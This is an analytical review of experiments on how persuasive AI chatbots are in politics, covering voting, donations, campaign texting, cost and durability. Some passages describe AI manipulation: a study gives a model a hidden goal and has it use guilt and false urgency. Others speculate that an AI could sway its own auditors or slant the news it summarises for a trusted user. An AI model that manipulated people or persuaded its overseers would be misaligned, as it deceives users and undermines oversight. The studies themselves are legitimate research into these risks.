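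Stated voting intentions changed too. In the American experiment, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. That figure compares two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so each had a smaller effect by itself. The share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a pro-Harris conversation, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one.

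Some of this was mobilisation. Each chatbot made its own candidate's supporters say they were 2 or 3 points more likely to vote. The researchers also told it to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, but it had no detectable effect on them.

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* suggests three reasons why the American shift was smaller. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. The United States has two main parties, while Canada and Poland have several. And asking a chatbot both to win over opponents and to discourage them from voting may have muddled its message. In Canada, the researchers dropped the instruction to discourage voting, so the experiments differ in too many ways to show which reason matters.

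Other evidence best supports the first explanation. Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, and support moved by more than 10 points, so Americans are not simply harder to persuade. This result fits the American survey experiments in which messages worked better when voters knew less about a candidate. Party loyalty alone doesn't explain the difference well, because candidates in Canada and Poland also represent parties.

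Even the American effect, though small, is larger than that of a typical campaign advertisement shown in a survey, which moved voting intentions by less than a percentage point in 2016 and 2020. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the American effect at 2 to 3 points on the 100-point scale and report that about a third of it, or roughly one point, remained a month later.

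In all three countries, chatbots made more false claims when they supported right-leaning candidates. Waldron notes that this matches research finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information.

### Donations and petitions

People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues ended their contest with a test involving money. They worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 of its canvassers or to an AI, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

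People gave 6.6p more than a comparison group after talking to a canvasser and 21.3p more after talking to the AI, a difference of 14.7p (interval 11.3p to 18.1p). Slightly more people donated after talking to the AI, but the larger difference was in how much each donor gave.

The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had done well in earlier experiments. The canvassers knew the cause well, but they are used to speaking with people rather than typing to a stranger about a £1 bonus. The result shows that AI can persuade people to donate small sums in a text conversation, but it is weaker evidence about who would be more persuasive on a doorstep.

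Those earlier experiments also raise doubts about how far the rest of this research applies to behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required them to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

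The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Telling the AI to use facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI combine every technique raised them by 23.7 points.

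Failing to find a correlation is, by itself, weak evidence that none exists. With only eight strategies, a true correlation anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive could produce an observed one of about 0.18. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so there was little variation to explain.

The better evidence is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. The extra signatures therefore came largely from mobilising existing supporters.

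### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their contest to a follow-up survey. Of the participants in the three policy experiments, 2,782 rated the same proposals again 5 to 10 months (typically 10) after their conversations.

| Persuader | Immediate effect (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | 95% interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
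| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

At the follow-up, only AI's effect was still detectable. Its lead over humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. AI had kept about 14% of its original effect and humans about 5%, but these estimates are too rough to show that AI's effect fades more slowly. The researchers had not published a plan for the follow-up in advance, although they reused the analysis they had planned for the original experiments. They found that differences in who came back could not explain AI's remaining lead.

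The researchers detected no lasting effect on giving. When people from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to an AI or a canvasser did not give detectably more than the comparison group.

Studies with shorter follow-ups had found that more of the effect lasted. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured remained after an average of 41 days. Those studies used other models and issues, so the figures do not show how a single effect fades over time, but they suggest that most of the loss comes in the first few weeks. None of the experiments tested whether talking to an AI repeatedly would maintain the effect.

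### What paid participants can and cannot show

Paying people to take part is a sound way to compare persuaders. In the contest, humans and AI talked to the same kind of participants about the same issues through the same chat window, so the payment cannot easily explain why AI won. The effect also lasted for months, which it probably would not have done if participants had just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

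Ordinary people with no training, paid £12 an hour, moved opinions by 4.7 points, while trained canvassers talking to voters face to face near an American general election moved votes by about half a point or less. The persuaders were human in both cases, so a large part of the gap between AI experiments and campaign trials must come from the setting, the issues and what researchers measure. Within the same experiment, AI was less than three times as persuasive as an untrained stranger and about one and a half times as persuasive as a champion debater.

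Participants had also agreed to a conversation before it began. Although they could leave the *Levers* chats after two exchanges without losing pay, they stayed for an average of seven. But people who sign up for online surveys may be more willing than most to discuss politics with a stranger or a machine. The experiments cannot show how many voters would start such a conversation unpaid, or stay for 14 minutes.

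No one argued for the other side, either. During an election, a voter who talks to one party's chatbot may hear from the other party the same day and may be warned that the chatbot is biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased.

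## Can AI get enough people to listen?

AI probably can't yet get enough people to listen if a campaign has to find the listeners itself. Most people ignore an invitation to discuss politics with a chatbot. At the reply rates that one texting company reports, a campaign that texted a million voters might gain between 250 and 1,000 votes, even under generous assumptions. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT don't have this problem because people already ask them about elections, but there is very little evidence on how the answers affect votes.

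### A chatbot against a video

Participants in paid experiments have already agreed to talk to the AI. A real campaign has to pay to reach people before it can persuade them, and in 2025 Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of both.

They began with two survey experiments. The first, with 5,198 people, compared a chatbot with the teacher's video about college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point index of immigration policies, and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. Support for the tuition policy itself rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still about 5 points higher at the follow-up. Whether the chatbot posed as a human or said it was an AI made no detectable difference.

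The second experiment, with 5,267 people, used a newer model and replaced the long video with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The topics were immigration, transgender people's access to restrooms and the minimum wage. The chatbot and the advertisements persuaded about the same share of people, and the advertisements did slightly better on the full five-point scale.

This tie is out of date because newer models outperform campaign videos. The cost estimates that Chen and colleagues based on it are still useful because they depend much more on the price of exposure than on the quality of the chatbot.

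### How much of a survey effect survives outside the survey?

Participants had to watch the videos and were told to pay attention, so the same video would have a smaller effect on YouTube. Chen and colleagues asked 17 academics and campaign professionals how much smaller it would be for unskippable ads, and 12 replied. Their median guess was that the real effect would be 14% of the survey effect, and individual guesses ranged from 1% to 60%.

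Chen and colleagues used the lowest guess, 1%, in their calculations, reasoning that real campaigns usually have tiny effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. Evidence on television advertising suggests a similar figure, since seeing a presidential advertisement in a survey appears to move votes roughly a hundred times as much as seeing one at home. But voters have firm opinions about presidential candidates, and more of the effect might survive for a less familiar policy.

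### The price of a persuaded voter

If 1% of the people who see an advertisement go on to listen to the AI, a lasting effect of 5 percentage points among those listeners averages 0.05 points across everyone who saw it, or one person persuaded per 2,000 viewings. Campaign professionals told the researchers that YouTube advertisements cost about $50 per thousand viewings in the 2024 election, so persuading one person would cost about $100.

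To estimate what the chatbot would cost to use, Chen and colleagues compared three ways of recruiting people to talk to it. They advertised on Meta's platforms, advertised there again with an offer of $1 for taking part, and calculated what recruitment would cost on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

| Recruitment | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
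|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | Not a separate trial | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column assumes that each conversation has the full lasting effect of 5 percentage points from the survey experiment. Chen and colleagues call the people persuaded "votes", but they measured support for a policy. Votes for a well-known candidate would cost more.

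The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because the researchers applied a 99% discount to the advertisements and none to the chatbot. The next table repeats the calculation with the same discount for both.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertising | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80–$120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |

Applying the same discount to both effects underestimates the chatbot, because the price of advertising includes people who weren't watching when the video played, whereas the price of a chatbot conversation covers only people who typed something. But if the median expert is right about advertising, it costs $7 per person persuaded, which is less than the chatbot costs even with no discount to the chatbot's effect. The newer models were 1.5 to 2.5 times as persuasive as the videos, which narrows this gap but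 doesn't close it.

Other assumptions also make the chatbot look more cost-effective. On Meta, a single typed statement counted as a conversation. Only 73 of the 102 people who were offered $1 made a second statement, and counting only those 73 raises the cost per person persuaded from $53 to about $73. Judging by the transcripts, people recruited through Meta also seemed to engage less than those on Prolific, where the 5-point effect was measured. Meta users may also have trusted the invitation more because it came from a university.

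The calculation also favors advertising by using the 5-point effect of the teacher's video, which is much longer than a normal campaign advertisement and which the researchers chose because it had worked so well before. But it assumes a price of $50 per thousand viewings, far above the $2.70 to $8.10 in Google's own figures.

So many of the assumptions are uncertain that comparing $48–$74 with $100 gives no reason to think chatbots are the better buy. The recruitment figures are more informative, even though the trials were small. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation on Meta, fewer than one in a hundred made two statements to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the invitation to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and persuade 57,000 people. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so chatbot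 conversations with all of them would persuade about 5,500.

### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections tried a cheaper way to start conversations by texting voters. A person usually wrote the first message, and an AI took over if the voter replied. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that Convos, one of the companies selling this service, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. The systems answer questions about the candidate and record what each voter cares about, so persuasion is only part of their purpose.

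Few candidates wanted to talk about using AI to text voters. One who did, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" but was using it anyway (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another seller, told NPR that about 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. If a campaign texts a million people, that means:

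- 50,000 to 100,000 people reply.
- 5,000 to 20,000 have a long conversation.
- At 5 percentage points per conversation, 250 to 1,000 of them change their vote.

Shorter exchanges and the first text, which everybody receives, might persuade a few more people. But the 5-point figure comes from paid participants discussing a policy, and the AI systems that argued for Harris or Trump in 2024 moved voting intentions by only about 2 points immediately after the conversation. For a prominent race, the estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

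The reply rate of 5% to 10% may also be too high. Santalucia also said that his company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. The reply rate fits those figures only if each person received several texts, or if many replies were too short to count as conversations, presumably including some from people who wanted the texts to stop.

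A Wisconsin campaign did worse than Santalucia's figures. Before the state's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided, on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, about 1% (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). If 10% to 20% of those who responded had long conversations, there were 1,000 to 2,000 such conversations, and at 5 points each they would have gained Taylor 50 to 100 votes.

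AI ought to be more persuasive in a race like this, because many voters know little about the candidates. The founder of Defend Our Courts said most residents were still unsure whom to support less than two months before the vote. But even if each long conversation had raised support by 10 percentage points, the campaign would have gained only 100 to 200 votes. Taylor won easily, but we can't tell from the result whether the texts helped.

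All these figures come from companies and groups with an interest in making the method look good, and none measures an effect on votes. Searches in early December 2026 found no published field trial of AI texting from the midterms. Such a trial would be easy to design, since a campaign could pick at random which voters to text. But it would need to be enormous, because a gain of 1,000 votes among a million people is a tenth of a percentage point, far below what most campaign trials can detect.

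### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from December 2025, argues that research on online persuasion has focused too much on how persuasive messages are. A message's total effect is its effect per person multiplied by the number of people it reaches. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. An ordinary message with a huge audience will therefore usually change more minds than a very persuasive one with an ordinary audience.

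In the contest with human experts, AI was a little over one and a half times as persuasive as the world champion debaters. Reply rates to texts varied more, from 1% in Wisconsin to 10% at the top of Santalucia's range. A campaign that raised its reply rate from 1% to 10% would gain far more than one that replaced a champion debater with an AI.

In the Meta trial, 8,253 people saw the invitation and 73 made at least two statements to the chatbot. At an effect of 5 percentage points, the chatbot would have persuaded about four of those 73. An unskippable video shown to all 8,253 would also have persuaded about four people if it kept 1% of its survey effect, and about 58 if it kept 14%.

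The argument has limits, because reach usually costs money and a more persuasive message therefore still helps on a fixed budget. Counting exposures also treats a glance at a post the same as a 14-minute conversation. But conversation would need an enormous advantage in persuasiveness to make up for an audience a hundred times smaller, and no experiment has found one that large.

AI could also reach people without asking them to chat. Chen and colleagues note that flooding social media with AI-written posts might be more cost-effective than using chatbots, though they did not test this. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI already writes a growing share of social media posts. They also expect platforms to tighten the checks on who may send messages, so a highly persuasive AI may not be able to reach its intended audience.

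### Do people object to AI campaigners?

People dislike the idea of AI campaigners, but this does not seem to make them less willing to talk to one. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. The researchers then described a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to get in touch. They randomly varied whether the campaigner was a human or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to offer information or to change the person's mind.

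In both countries, people judged the AI version less acceptable, by 0.5 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They thought slightly worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. But their interest in taking part was almost the same for the AI and the human, a little below the middle of the scale. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the AI, perhaps because arguing with a machine is less awkward.

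These were reactions to a paragraph of text. It is much easier to say you might talk to a campaign's chatbot than to do it, so the reply rates in Wisconsin are a better guide to behaviour. The damage to the organisation's reputation deserves more attention than it gets, because only a few of the people who receive a text message will have a conversation that might persuade them, while everyone who realises that an AI is behind it could think a little less of the sender. Nobody has measured whether that loses votes.

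NPR reports that North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose in the first message if recipients are talking to a virtual assistant. This disclosure may not weaken the argument, since in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots identified as AI persuaded people just as well as those presented as human.

AI is less persuasive when people suspect it of political bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most economists reject, such as that rent control makes housing more affordable or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation in which ChatGPT argued for the economists' view. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a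 photograph of Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes ChatGPT, with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced the effect by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. People who read the warning wrote more and argued back more, so they had not simply stopped listening.

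Nearly three-quarters of the effect remained even after an explicit attack on the chatbot's neutrality. But the conversations were about economic beliefs, and the chatbot had no candidate to promote. A campaign can't easily get the advantage of seeming neutral, because its own chatbot is openly partisan from the first message. Voters on the other side may therefore discount what it says more heavily than participants did here.

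### When voters start the conversation

Many voters now consult chatbots on their own initiative, which is the strongest reason to doubt that limited exposure will keep protecting them. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported just before the midterms that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. She cites a Pew Research Center survey from earlier that year, in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information.

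That is roughly one adult in five, or about 55 million people. The figure covers information of every kind, so the share who ask about politics must be smaller. But if only one in ten of these people asked a chatbot about an election, they would have at least 5.5 million conversations, around 200 times as many as Vector Political reported, without any campaign paying for them.

The effect on an election would depend on whether the answers mostly favoured one side. If chatbots gave different people different advice, the errors would largely cancel out in the vote totals. But 5.5 million conversations would shift 110,000 votes across the country if every answer favoured the same party and moved votes by 2 percentage points, about as much as the pro-Harris chatbot did in 2024. That is a worst case, because the pro-Harris chatbot had instructions to persuade, and most of its effect would have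 faded within weeks. However, people may return to the same chatbot many times, which could sustain the effect or add to it.

A slanted chatbot of this kind would resemble Fox News more than a campaign, because people would keep coming back to it by choice. People who ask it a question have also shown they want an answer, unlike most people who get a campaign text. Those who ask may be less settled in their views than other voters, or more interested in politics and harder to persuade.

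There is little direct evidence on how chatbots affect people's votes. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot that gave people information about a ballot, and found no clear effect on whether they reported voting or on which way they voted. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots that try to inform, but it doesn't show what a chatbot with a consistent slant would do, because there is no reason to expect information that favours neither side to push votes in one direction.

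Public trust in these systems may not last either. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, most people who saw no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. But President Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke", and some left-wing organisers have urged people to stop using ChatGPT. If voters come to see chatbots as partisan, as many Americans already see news channels, they may listen mainly to the ones that agree with them.

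For now, the companies that run the chatbots have the audience that campaigns are struggling to recruit. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could tilt an election by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Chen and colleagues worry about outsiders who gain control of a system that people trust for political advice. A company could estimate the effect of either in advance with a trial like the one Meta allowed on its political advertisements. It could randomly vary the slant of its chatbot's answers among users who had agreed to take part, then compare how they voted.

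## Do the limits lie in human psychology or in weak persuaders?

The limits lie in both human psychology and weak persuaders. A better persuader changes more minds once people are listening, so the leaflets and canvassers in earlier trials missed some people who could have been persuaded. But skill does little to win people's attention, and so far it has not clearly stopped the effects from fading or rivals from countering them.

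### What each explanation predicts

If campaigns have failed because their persuaders were weak, a better persuader should move the same kind of people further. In the contest with human experts, AI moved opinion further than even the elite debaters did, on the same issues and in the same chat window. Participants could evidently be persuaded further than the human experts had persuaded them.

If psychology sets the limit, persuasive effects should level off as persuaders improve, fade after the conversation, and be smaller among people with firm opinions or strong loyalties. Most of AI's effect did fade within a year. Loyalty or familiarity with the candidates also matters, since chatbots moved voting intentions by only about 2 points in the 2024 presidential race. Knowledge reduced AI's advantage a little. Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI led human persuaders by 7.0 points among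 people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more.

Flattening is harder to judge. If a bigger or newer AI changes people's minds no more than an older one did, people may have reached the limit of how far they can be persuaded, or the AI may not have improved at persuading.

### Four steps to a vote

To win a vote, a campaign has to reach someone (exposure), convince them (acceptance), keep them convinced until election day (retention) and withstand the other side's replies. A better persuader helps far more with some of these steps than with others.

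Skill in argument doesn't increase exposure, because people decide whether to answer before they hear any argument. Only about 1% of the Wisconsin voters who got AI texts in 2026 responded. A campaign can raise that rate by testing opening lines, but its texts still compete with everything else on the voter's phone.

Skill helps mainly in getting people to accept a message, which is also where AI has gained most. But a voter who strongly prefers one candidate can move several points towards the other without changing her vote. Similarly, appeals to rebels and soldiers worked mostly on men who were already close to leaving.

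How long persuasion lasts seems to depend more on the listener, and on what the listener hears afterwards, than on the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that AI's effects fade faster than those of humans, though they had some reason to expect it. AI's long, rapid messages give people less chance to argue back, and opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend not to last.

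However skilled a persuader is, rivals can reply, and they can buy the same AI. They can also warn voters about AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning gave people some protection when they saw it before talking to an AI that was trying to change their views.

### What a better persuader would be worth

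Suppose a campaign contacts a million people and 10,000 of them have a proper conversation with its AI. In the college tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, persuasion moved support by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points after five weeks. If votes shifted as much as support did after five weeks, the campaign would gain 500 votes. The table shows the effect of improving one factor at a time.

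| Change | Conversations | Lasting effect (pp) | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 5 | 500 |
| The AI is twice as persuasive | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| The effect never fades | 10,000 | 13 | 1,300 |
| Ten times as many people talk to it | 100,000 | 5 | 5,000 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because multiplying any of these numbers by ten would give 5,000 votes. The more important difference is how far each one could rise. Perfect retention would multiply the total by only 2.6, and a tenfold rise in persuasiveness would mean a lasting effect of 50 points, which no experiment has come near. Exposure could rise much further if anyone can find a way to raise it, because 99% of the people contacted never had a conversation.

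The starting figure is also generous, because 5 to 10 months after the contest, AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points. At that size, the same 10,000 conversations would yield 190 votes.

This calculation leaves out several things that could make AI more valuable. Someone who switches from the opponent changes the margin by two votes, and people who have changed their minds may talk to their friends. Hackenburg and colleagues also found sizeable effects of AI on political behaviour in their petition experiments. These need not match the effects on opinion, so a calculation based on changed opinions could miss a gain in turnout. Other omissions could make AI less valuable. The calculation ignores the rival's AI and any irritation among the 990,000 people who never replied. It also assumes that those who talked to the AI would otherwise have heard nothing, when some might have met a canvasser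 or watched an advertisement.

### Bigger models and single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of flattening. In April and May 2024, the researchers recruited 25,982 American adults and showed most of them a message of about 200 words on one of ten policy issues. People wrote some of the messages, and 24 language models wrote the rest. The smallest model had 70 million parameters (the values a model learns in training), and the researchers assumed that the largest had at least 300 billion.

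A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The curve the researchers had planned to fit implies that a model ten times larger would add about 2.9 points. A curve that levels off sooner fitted the data somewhat better, and it implies that going from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion would add less than a point. A third curve fitted less well but would allow future models to gain as much as 5 points. The data therefore favour a forecast of small gains but don't rule out larger ones.

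Larger models seem to have done better mainly because the small ones did the task badly. The weakest wrote garbled messages, wandered off the subject or argued for the wrong side. After the researchers adjusted for these failures, size no longer clearly predicted how persuasive a model was. The largest models already had the maximum score for coherence, so they had no room to improve by writing more clearly.

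This is good evidence of a limit on what a short message can do, but it doesn't establish a limit on what people will accept. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, so the people reading the messages had not reached their limit. Also, nobody had trained the models in the single-message study to persuade, and such training later added about 2 points to the effect of open models. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, similarly suggests that beyond a certain size, better training data and fine-tuning may matter more than making a model bigger.

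### Tailoring and manipulation

A persuader who knows the audience should do better than one who doesn't. Lisa Argyle and her colleagues examined this in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, with 1,862 Americans in a study of immigration and 1,819 in a study of how schools handle controversial subjects. GPT-4 gave one group a generic argument and a second group an argument tailored to their background and views. It argued with a third group over six turns. It held a "motivational interview" with a fourth group, asking questions meant to bring out people's own doubts without offering any arguments.

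The methods moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The interview had no clear effect on views of immigration. The studies could reliably detect only differences of about 2 points or more, so tailoring might still have helped by about a point.

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested targeting more strictly in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They gave GPT-4 a reader's real characteristics, false ones or none, and found that messages based on the real ones were not significantly more persuasive. Sandra Matz and her colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. People in one of their studies rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched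 their ideology, and were willing to give slightly more to politicians who used matching messages. But people may call a message persuasive because they already agree with it, and a campaign gains little by persuading people who already agree.

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accept that stronger models may benefit from personal data. The next year, the *Levers* experiments tested several ways of using such data with newer models, and none increased persuasion by more than a percentage point.

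AI might be more persuasive if it argued unfairly. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them. The researchers instructed the model either to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, or not to deceive anyone.

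In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one such technique, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed more minds about policy than the cards did, and the difference between the two versions was not significant. Manipulation did strengthen more people's existing preferences about investments and reverse more people's preferences about supplements.

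Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less opinion change, while disparaging other people and sowing doubt were associated with more. These are only correlations, and an AI may resort to guilt because the person is already resisting. The researchers also could not ethically try to do anyone real harm, so a ruthless persuader with months to work on a vulnerable person might have more effect. In ordinary political argument, though, there is little sign that manipulation is much more persuasive than honest methods.

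Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Some of that difference may reflect how people in each country answer surveys, but it is still a reason to doubt that human psychology sets the same limit on persuasion everywhere.

### Why older comparisons found a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders. The estimated gap was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. A reader in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that AI had reached the same natural limit on persuasion as humans.

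The later contest with experts shows that it had not. Hölbling and colleagues stopped collecting studies in May 2025, and some of the work they included used GPT-3, a model from 2020. More importantly, the AI sent only a single message in seven of their 12 comparisons. AI's advantage over experts seems to come from how much it can write during a conversation, so we would expect a tie when both sides are limited to one short text.

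Hölbling and colleagues found signs that AI does relatively better in conversation, but only in an analysis that fitted several factors to 12 results. The same analysis made GPT-3 look more persuasive than GPT-4, which suggests that it was partly fitting noise.

In these studies, holding a conversation and supplying more material produced large gains in persuasion, while larger models, personal data and manipulation produced smaller or less reliable ones.

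### Does repetition add up?

If persuasion fades, an AI could try to persuade the same person again the next week at almost no cost. Whether that would work depends on whether the effects accumulate, which nobody knows.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) tested how partisan news changes opinions and how long the changes last. In November 2017, Americans read an article from Fox News against legalising marijuana, one from the left-leaning channel MSNBC in favour, or one about grocery shopping. They read another article a week later. A single Fox article shifted opinion by 0.14 standard deviations, and the effect was still detectable after two weeks. In a later experiment, an MSNBC video raised the average number of technology companies that people wanted to break up by 0.49, and about half of that increase remained after a week. One short item can evidently affect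 opinions for longer than many campaign trials suggest, at least on issues where people have less settled views.

They found no reliable sign that two articles did more than one. But their estimate was so rough that the effect of two Fox articles could have been anywhere from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. No combination of first and second articles had more than 148 readers. They calculate that a proper test would need about 11,000 people in its simplest form and 33,000 in the form they used, assuming the second article worked as well as the first. They expect it to work less well, which would mean the test needs more people.

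Baum and colleagues conclude that such an experiment is out of reach for most researchers. That is too pessimistic for AI, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If a conversation moved opinion three times as far as the Fox article did, the simplest design would need about 1,200 people, and the *Levers* project recruited nearly 77,000.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) seems to come closest to testing whether the effects of repeated conversations with an AI add up. In the study, 770 Italian adults talked to the same AI once a week for four weeks, always about the same subject, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, they reported how far it had changed their views. Their answers could show whether people feel less moved by the fourth conversation than by the first,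 but not whether the effects add up, because there was no comparison group that did not talk to an AI. Fewer than a third of those who registered completed all four sessions, which hints that it may be hard to keep people coming back to a conversation they did not choose.

### The dispute over superhuman persuasion

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known case against alarm over AI-generated misinformation in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so producing more of it will have little effect. They also expected better fakes to matter little, because propagandists could already make convincing ones. They saw little evidence that personalised messages work especially well.

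Their argument about demand has held up well, as the reply rates to campaign texts suggest, and so has their doubt about personalisation. But they were writing before the large trials of AI conversation, about content that people come across, such as false articles. An AI that answers a voter's own objections for 14 minutes has turned out to be considerably more persuasive than they led readers to expect.

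Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, predicted the same year that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. AI is now superhuman in the sense that it is more persuasive than the best human persuaders anyone has tested in a typed conversation, but it is still far from being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. Just over half of the people who opposed a proposal at the start of the contest still did not support it after talking to an AI, even though the proposals concerned policy questions that few people saw as part of their identity.

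Those who expect AI to be more persuasive can fairly reply that the trials understate how persuasive it could become. A typical conversation lasted a few minutes, with an AI that had no memory of the person and would never speak to them again. They can also point out that the limits on mass persuasion protect crowds better than individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI with harmful aims could influence the people who audit it. Such an AI would already have the auditors' full attention, and it might need to persuade only one of them on a single occasion.

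I find neither camp's strongest conclusion convincing for elections. *Misinformation Reloaded?* underrates how persuasive a conversation can be, and people who predict superhuman persuasion tend to overlook how the conversation would start.

### What no trial has tested

A personal assistant that someone uses every day could overcome all four obstacles at once. The user starts the conversation, so the assistant has no trouble reaching them. After months of good advice about recipes and tax forms, they might trust it on politics too. It could return to a subject whenever the effect began to fade, and if it also summarised the news, it could leave out the other side's reply.

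Some evidence supports parts of this. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment with about 600 people in which spoken conversations with an AI shifted opinions even though nobody had told the AI to persuade. The direction and size of the shift depended on the stance the AI took. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. They raise this as a possible advantage for human persuaders, since AI has only outperformed people who were strangers to those they were persuading. A trusted AI assistant might come to share that advantage.

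The assistant could also lose people's trust. People discount what a chatbot says if they suspect it of political bias, and one that kept steering conversations towards a candidate would make its bias obvious. A slant in which news it mentioned would be harder to notice. Regular Fox viewers had heard little about some of Donald Trump's failures until researchers paid them to watch CNN, and someone who gets all their news from one assistant would have even less chance of finding out what was missing. A trial to test this would have to last for months and vary what the assistant told people about the news, with their consent.

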